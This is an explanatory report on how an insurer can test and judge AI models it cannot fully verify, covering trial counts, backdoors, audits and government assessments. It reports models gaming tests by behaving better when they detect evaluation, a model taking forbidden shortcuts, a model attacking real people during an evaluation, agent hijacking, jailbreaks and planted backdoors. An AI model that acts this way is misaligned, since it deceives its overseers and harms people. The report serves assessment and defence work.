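CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that their access to the model limited them to a few cybersecurity tests. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. A gap of two or three points between scores from different reports may therefore reflect differences in the test set-ups more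 than differences between the models.

The two institutes also gave K3 a simulated company network to attack, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. One success is enough to show that K3 can do it in a network with no active defenders and a deliberately planted way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If all ten had failed, that would not have shown that K3 couldn't do it.

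### How many trials an organisation needs

The insurer mostly wants to know how rarely its model fails, and a simple rule gives the size of test it needs. Suppose it runs n independent trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

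After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may well be lower, but the test hasn't ruled out 100 failures in 100,000 requests.

If there are failures, the numerator gets larger. The insurer's directors set a limit of one bad letter in 200. The table shows how many test letters are needed to show that the rate is within that limit, and the probability that a good model, with a true rate of one in 1,000, would pass.

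| Failures allowed | Upper bound | Letters needed | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,260 | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2,100 | 98% |

The insurer's earlier test therefore didn't settle the matter with two bad letters in 600, but two in 1,260 would have. A test that allows no failures in 600 letters needs fewer letters, but it would reject the good model nearly half the time. The insurer has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 600 letters, sees a failure and keeps adding letters until the result passes, it has given a bad model several chances to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

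If the people marking these letters notice only 80% of the faults, 3,000 apparently clean trials give a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The number of trials needed also rises quickly as the limit gets stricter. To show that an agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 clean trials. To show fewer than one in a million, it would need three million, more than a company with a few hundred staff could check by hand.

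The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the insurer gets its 3,000 letters by running 30 files 100 times each. If a fault depends mainly on what is in the file, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Running 3,000 different files once each would be a much better test.

### When real use differs from the test

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the work the model will do. Suppose the insurer tests 3,000 typed files without a failure, but 2% of its real files contain handwritten figures and the model misreads 30% of those. The model will fail on 600 files in 100,000, six times the bound, and testing more typed files won't reveal the problem.

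Drawing files at random from recent work helps, as does then separately testing the kinds that are rare but risky. If 300 handwritten files produced no failures, the failure rate for handwritten files would be at most 1%. Since they make up 2% of the work, they would add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. But separate testing only works for differences between files that somebody has thought of.

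Testers can easily overlook how a system's behavior varies by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. An insurer whose customers write in several languages should test in all of them.

The rule fails altogether when somebody chooses inputs to make the system fail. A fraudster who wants to hijack the claims agent can try many hidden instructions and use the one that works. The failure rate on ordinary repair estimates doesn't predict how the agent will handle that instruction. A better measure for such cases is how much effort an attack takes, which is roughly what CAISI's search program recorded.

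### Backdoors

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, so a test of 3,000 ordinary letters would almost certainly miss it. The 0.1% bound would still be correct for ordinary letters, but someone who knew the trigger could put it in every claim they made.

Backdoors can be hard to find for a more fundamental reason than the number of possible triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". It proves that someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that black-box testing cannot find. With any feasible amount of computing, a tester could not find even one input on which the backdoored model and a clean one differ. But someone with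 the secret key could make a small change to almost any input and get the answer they wanted.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The insurer makes the same assumption when it trusts the signature on a model file, so rejecting it here would be awkward. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for some simple kinds of model, though not for large language models. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, even a tester with the weights and the training data could not tell that one of these simple models had a backdoor.

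Both results show what a skilled attacker could do, so no supplier can honestly offer black-box test results as proof that a model has no such backdoor. They don't show that any model on sale has one, or that the cruder backdoors people may make are hard to find.

An honest developer can also ship a backdoor without knowing it, if someone else has put poisoned documents into the training data. In October 2025, researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably.

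In this study, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and an attacker could easily write that many web pages. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be very hard with the enormous collections that developers use today. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers did not show that 250 documents would be enough for subtler behaviour, such as approving a particular person's claims, or for much larger models.

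### A possible accident that resembles a backdoor

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek-R1 that shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from an accident. Its researchers asked the model to write programs and added details that had nothing to do with the code. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request contained no sensitive details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The model refused 45% of the time when the program was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

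A tester would easily notice the refusals but not the extra flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 19% to 27.2%, a tester would need about 400 programs with the sensitive detail and 400 without it, and would first have to suspect that the detail mattered. A buyer who tested only ordinary requests would have measured the 19% rate correctly but would not have learned how the sensitive detail changed the system's behavior.

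CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have had the side effect of making it write worse code for these groups. It did not think DeepSeek had intended this. The explanation is plausible, since training often has unintended effects, but the study doesn't establish it. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits if companies worry about foreign models. Its figures cover one model and are now more than a year old, so they are a reason to run a similar comparison on a new model, but they don't show how that model behaves.

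A behavioural test can't usually reveal whether someone intended a fault. The damage to a customer whose program has a hole in it is the same either way, but intent matters more for what the insurer does next. If the fault is accidental, the developer will probably want to know about it and fix it, and the insurer can look for similar faults by testing ordinary variations of its own work. If someone planted it, there may be others where the insurer would not think to look, and the insurer has less reason to trust the developer's assurance that it has fixed the problem. The poisoning experiment shows that someone other than the developer may be responsible, so the insurer should be slow to accuse anyone.

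### What detection tools can do

Tools for finding backdoors work best when the tester has the model's weights. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, identifies possible triggers in it, and checks whether the model reacts to them as a backdoored model would. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. But the scanner can't examine a hosted model, and it works best when the trigger always leads to much the same output, so it could easily miss a trigger that makes code slightly less secure.

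Testers can also monitor the model's internal numbers as it runs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a simple classifier using these numbers could almost perfectly separate replies in which a backdoor was active from other replies. Colleagues had planted those backdoors for research, and the researchers warned that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect. In a related experiment the same year, standard safety training failed to remove planted backdoors, so a developer's statement that it has trained its model thoroughly for safety doesn't rule out a backdoor.

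A 2025 exercise suggests that testers find more when they have more access to a system. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. The exercise covered only four teams and one model, but the result is what one would expect.

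An insurer that downloads its model could therefore run a scanner for backdoors, and an alarm would be worth investigating. A clean result deserves less weight. It should lower the insurer's suspicion only to the extent that the scanner reliably catches the kind of backdoor the insurer is worried about, and nobody has a good estimate of how often it catches subtle ones.

### Models that recognise a test

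Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, that put Chinese models into invented scenarios, adapted from an Anthropic test, in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation. In a few months, these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80%. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

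The newest figures are higher. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. UK AISI treats this as one of several signs that oversight is getting harder.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an attempt to measure how often this awareness does affect behavior. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal numbers during audits. In 43% of the audits, they linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether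 those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to do so. When the first line of the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

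The insurer can work out how bad the problem could be. Let f be the failure rate in a test and a the share of test cases that the model recognises. If it never fails in those cases, its failure rate in the rest is

f / (1 − a).

With f = 2% and a = 90%, that comes to 20%. The same reasoning applies to a run with no failures. If the model recognised 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, only 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%.

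This worst case is too pessimistic for much of the insurer's work. A model that can't read a handwritten 7 will probably not read it better because it detects signs of a test. Such signs are more likely to affect conduct, such as whether an agent takes shortcuts, exceeds its permissions or reports its own mistakes. The Neo Research scenarios were also dramatic, whereas a real claims file that reaches the model through the usual software looks like ordinary work. The insurer can test with such files and then check whether the model does as well in its first months of real use.

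A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less marked behaviour.

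Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad conduct in a test seriously even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. The insurer could do the same. If an agent pays a made-up claim that it should have refused, knowing the claim was fake is a poor excuse, because the agent may one day mistake a real claim for a fake one.

The House Homeland Security Committee rightly warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. But the highest awareness figures here are for American models, and neither the poisoning experiment nor Goldwasser's theorem depends on where a model was made. An insurer choosing between the foreign model and the one it now rents should run the same tests on both.

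### Changes after the test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, four weeks after CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the new version uses the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

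Those figures come from two organisations, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

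In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their own simulated tests. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The safeguards may have become weaker, or the two groups may have used different techniques. It is impossible to tell without running the same test on both versions.

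An insurer that had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could keep the file and go on using the July assessment. If a hosted service moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, its customers could no longer use that assessment, even though both versions have the same base model and nearly the same name. Customers of a hosted service should ask the host to notify them before an update and to keep both versions available for some weeks.

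During those weeks, the insurer can give both versions the same files and look only at those where the outcome changed. Suppose that, out of 600 letters, the update turns 12 from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would happen about 3.5% of the time. That is fair evidence that the new version is worse at the insurer's letters, whatever the developer claims about its general ability. Comparing the two versions' overall error rates would take many more letters to show the same thing.

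The insurer can also invalidate a test by giving the agent new tools, even if the model stays the same. It might start with an agent that reads claims files and drafts letters, then let it search the web, and a year later let it issue payments. Web access exposes the agent to text that anybody can write, which gives attackers a new way to hijack it. GLM-5.2's refusals also showed that good behavior without tools is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has them.

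Less obvious changes can also alter the results, such as a new standing instruction, a quantised copy of the model, or fine-tuning on the insurer's own letters. A change in the work can too, for example when the insurer starts selling policies in another country and receives forms that it never tested. The insurer should record the model version, instructions, tools and kinds of document with each test result, so that whoever changes one of them can see which tests to repeat. After a new instruction about letter style, a test on 600 letters might be enough. Before letting the agent make payments, the insurer would need new hijacking tests and many more trials, because the earlier tests measured mistakes that a clerk could still correct.

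## When can an organisation rely on someone else's assessment?

An insurer with a few hundred staff can mark 1,260 test letters. It can't easily build a simulated company network or search for new ways to hijack an agent, as government institutes have done, so for questions like these it has to use other people's work. Before relying on an assessment, it should ask about four things:

- Access: What could the assessors see and do? With only an API, they can count mistakes but can't examine the weights, the training data or the developer's internal records.
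- Independence: Do the assessors gain if the supplier looks good, or if it looks bad? A supplier's rival can be as biased as the supplier.
- Match: Did they examine the version the buyer would use, on the kind of job the buyer has in mind?
- Method: Have they published enough for someone else to repeat the work or find a mistake in it?

Doing well on one of these doesn't make up for failing another. The Anthropic researchers who got past GLM-5.3's safeguards could test its weights as thoroughly as they liked, but they work for a competitor of its developer and they chose what to test. Even a flawless study of how well GLM-5.3 writes attack code wouldn't help much in predicting how well it summarises claims.

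### What developers publish about their own models

A developer has the best access to its own model and the most to gain from a good result. Its report can still be useful because a buyer can try to reproduce specific published claims, but often there is no report.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a result to a specific model for only 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models, or 1.1%, had a result published by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that it could not tie to a specific model.

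The companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that this may also be true of DeepSeek's v3.2, whose system card mentions no safety evaluations. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, has also tested some Chinese models. It released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found serious risks, but it has anonymised most of its reported results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A buyer can learn that some Chinese models have a certain weakness, but usually not which ones.

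The 3.6% figure probably understates how often these companies publish results for their main models. The count averages about 95 releases per company, so it very likely includes many minor variants, as well as models from 2021 and 2022, when few developers published such tests. The figure also doesn't show that American developers do better, because SemiAnalysis did not count their releases and nobody else seems to have done so in a comparable way. The closest comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates the practices of companies from both countries but not their individual releases. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. It also recommended that the American company Meta set up a way to audit its own safety framework.

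### Why a careful developer may have no reward for being careful

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the market for used cars, including the bad ones that Americans call lemons.

Suppose a careful developer's model is worth $100,000 a year to the insurer and costs $80,000 to supply, while a careless developer's is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. Suppose also that competition between buyers pushes prices up to whatever buyers think a model is worth. If the insurer can't tell the two kinds apart and half of all developers are careful, a model is worth $70,000 to it on average, so it won't pay more than that. The careful developers can't cover their costs at $70,000 and leave the market. Buyers then realise that only careless developers remain, and the price falls to $40,000. If q is the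 share of careful developers, they can stay only if

100q + 40(1 − q) ≥ 80, so q ≥ 2/3.

The AI market is less bleak than the one Akerlof described, because customers discover ordinary mistakes by using a model, and a large developer has a reputation to lose. His argument applies best to faults that customers can't see even after months of use, such as a backdoor or weak security around the weights.

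A careful developer can escape the trap by doing something that a careless one could not profitably copy. A web page of safety promises won't work, since it costs both about the same. An audit might. Say it costs $10,000, a careful developer always passes, and a careless one passes with probability r. A careless developer that applies can expect a profit, in thousands of dollars, of

100r + 40(1 − r) − 20 − 10 = 10 + 60r.

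A careless developer makes $20,000 without applying, so it will stay away only if r, its chance of passing, is below one in six. The audit therefore has to catch more than five out of six careless developers. If it catches only half, all the careless developers apply. Starting from equal numbers, a third of the certified developers would then be careless, and a certified model would be worth $80,000 on average. That is less than a careful developer's costs of $90,000 including the audit, so careful developers leave, just as they did when there was no audit.

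An audit that is easy to pass can be nearly worthless, even if it is expensive. Informative audits are hard to design for AI. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, gives two reasons: people can use a general-purpose system for harmful as well as harmless purposes, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. Brundage points out that safety claims can be hard to verify even for cars, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and cut emissions only during them.

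### Auditors that the supplier chooses

A company that wants an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this effect in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories later polluted less.

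Language models are much harder to measure than smokestacks, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would probably find it easier to do so. The insurer should ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone rechecks the work. It should also check that a certificate covers what it needs assessed, since one for ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers the organisation and not its models.

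METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly avoids the problem of payment. It took no money from Anthropic for an assessment of the company this autumn, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR.

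These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, because it has published several that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, explains why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument consists of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the argument. Such a review might catch errors, but it should not count as an outside opinion.

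Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

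The reasons for the review's verdict matter more to a buyer than the verdict itself, because they determine how long it will hold. Someone who read only the verdict would take the review as an endorsement. For example, an agent that has never paid a false claim because it can't make payments is safe only until someone lets it make them. Similarly, a judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, even if the developer's safeguards stay the same.

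Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any of it or veto publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because buyers never see the reviews a developer blocks. When a supplier sends the insurer a favourable review, the insurer should therefore ask whether the assessor was free to publish an unfavourable one.

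The report and the review are also a poor match for the insurer's question, because they are about catastrophic harm, largely from Anthropic's use of its models inside the company. An insurer that rents a Claude model to draft letters can learn from them how candid its supplier is about risk, but not how often the letters will be wrong.

### How deeply an assessor can look

METR assessed Anthropic or its models several times in 2026, with very different access:

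| Published | What METR had to work with | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | An API to Claude Mythos 5, plus a little information from Anthropic | Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks |
| October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Risk from misalignment was probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
| November 5 | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, about 15 interviews and internal data | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

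The table shows what limits each kind of access can have, but it isn't a controlled comparison because these assessments answered different questions. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. METR would have needed harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic chose to share.

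By November, METR could look at Anthropic's own data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The same work led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Several people have proposed naming levels of access, so that readers can tell how deeply an assessor looked. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished black-box and white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which includes the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which runs from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to catch a developer trying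 to deceive the auditor. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling in September for every leading AI company to give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's.

A common scale for how thoroughly auditors examine a system would help buyers, since "independently audited" can currently mean anything from an afternoon with an API to months in the developer's offices. But a high level would only show that the audit was thorough, and a supplier could advertise it without mentioning what the auditor found. More access also isn't always worth paying for. Black-box tests on the insurer's own files are enough to estimate how often a model gets a sum wrong in a letter, though an auditor would need access inside the developer to find out whether it protects its weights from theft.

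### The objection that deep access exposes secrets

An auditor who has seen how a company trains its models could leak the method or take it to the next client. Developers also worry about what the published report will reveal. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

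This concern is fair, because leading developers compete partly on training methods, and someone who worries about the pace of AI has a further reason not to spread them. But the redactions make METR's work harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well. According to METR, much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it meant. Bot Mutiny reports that even METR's benchmark-based estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the choice of analysis.

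Brundage suggests that a neutral auditor could confirm specific claims without passing on the underlying evidence. He also suggests that governments could require every company to disclose the same information, so that none loses by going first, or that two parties could share a little at a time as trust grows. Inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production in ways that protect the owners' trade secrets.

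Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that the science does not yet support the way people talk about auditing and verifying. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that someone could prove or disprove. Cotra wants the evidence made public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

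Which of them is right depends on the claim. A chemical inspector knows what a banned substance is and can test for it. An AI auditor could confirm that the version on a supplier's servers is the one that passed the tests, or that none of the training text came from another company's model, without showing the insurer any secrets. Most of what a buyer wants to know from an auditor is this specific. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is a much broader claim. Two competent auditors with the same evidence could disagree about it, so Cotra's objection is hard to answer for claims like that.

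If secrecy is unavoidable, the assessor can at least describe what is missing. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Assessors can also record what changed between versions. When Anthropic planned revisions to its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A buyer can ask the auditor of a much smaller supplier to do the same.

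### Government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on suppliers for income and can often get access that a private buyer can't, but governments favour some suppliers over others.

CAISI's work on Chinese models, for example, does well on method, since its report on GLM-5.2 is detailed enough for others to copy what it did. CAISI lists the developer's reported results alongside its own and notes where the developer reported none, as with agent security. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

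CAISI's independence from the supplier's rivals is more doubtful. When CAISI announced its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and promised continued American leadership. CAISI did the evaluation in response to a White House plan that directs it to study Chinese models, including for "malign foreign influence". CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government.

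The numbers may still be right. An institute that answers to politicians has little need to falsify results when it can choose which questions to ask and which results to headline. For example, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on one American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. That is worth knowing, but faults are far more likely to show up in Chinese models on such a test than in American ones, which may have faults it doesn't measure.

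CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's perfect record against known hijacking attacks. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart, which has less of a stake in American sales. The insurer can use CAISI's measurements and draw its own conclusions from them. If its decision would depend on a single measurement, it should look for a second assessor with different interests or rerun that test itself.

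The White House's arrangement for reviewing models is much harder to use. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had presented a voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, which agreed to it, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. The president's June order had also allowed officials to classify the benchmarking process that determines which models are covered.

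There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train on published test questions and attackers could learn from tests of dangerous abilities. But CAISI keeps the tasks in its PortBench test private and still describes what they measure, so an assessor can withhold its questions without hiding its scope or thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public.

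A supplier might one day tell the insurer that its model has been through the White House review. The insurer would learn that the supplier had volunteered and that the model was probably powerful, but it could not find out what standard the officials applied or whether a model can fail. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, so the insurer should not count the lack of a review against such a model. Some open-weight developers told Nolan they fear that customers will hold the lack of a review against them and choose "government-approved" closed models instead.

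### Countries with few assessors of their own

Most governments have no body like CAISI, and organisations in many countries will find few local auditors either. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, who describe shortages of time, computing, money and trained people. India initially set aside roughly $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil roughly $7 million, compared with $65 million for the UK's institute and $82 million for the American one in 2025. Certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and funds to take on AI work, and ISO/IEC 42001 is still poorly understood there.

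Testing is expensive even for a well-funded university. Stanford's HELM project, which compared 30 language models across 42 scenarios, spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time on open ones. A buyer assessing one model for one job needs far less, but still needs people who know how to design a test.

Organisations in these countries therefore have to rely heavily on foreign assessments, which often don't fit their circumstances well. Dias gives the example of BBQ, a widely used test of bias in language models. It covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not caste, a common ground for discrimination in India. Indian researchers had to rewrite the question templates, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures before they could start testing.

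An insurer in Mumbai that downloads GLM-5.2 could still make good use of CAISI's hijacking results, at least for English documents, since it would be running the same weights against the same kind of attack. A good score on BBQ would not show whether the model treats claimants differently because their surnames suggest a particular caste. The insurer could begin to test this by running a few hundred of its own claims files twice, changing only the surname.

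## What can an organisation do when it cannot verify a system?

Suppose the insurer has questioned the developer, tested the model on its own files and read what outsiders have published about it. The insurer still can't tell exactly what text the model learned from, or whether somebody planted a backdoor. It can use the model anyway with safeguards that limit any damage, test it where its mistakes affect nobody, or decline to use it. Companies and governments have recently made each of these choices.

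### How Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, one on homeland security and one on China, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental company Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

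The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers. It had 25 approved Chinese model families in use, counting only those that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

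Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. This saved them money, but it also means no supplier owes them a warning or compensation if the model has a fault. At Airbnb's volumes, if the model left something important out of one summary in 10,000, it would produce 25 bad summaries a day.

### The argument over dependence

The chairmen of the two committees compare Chinese models with Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to trace than equipment, and expects licence terms to get worse once companies depend on the models. Some new licences already require large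 commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

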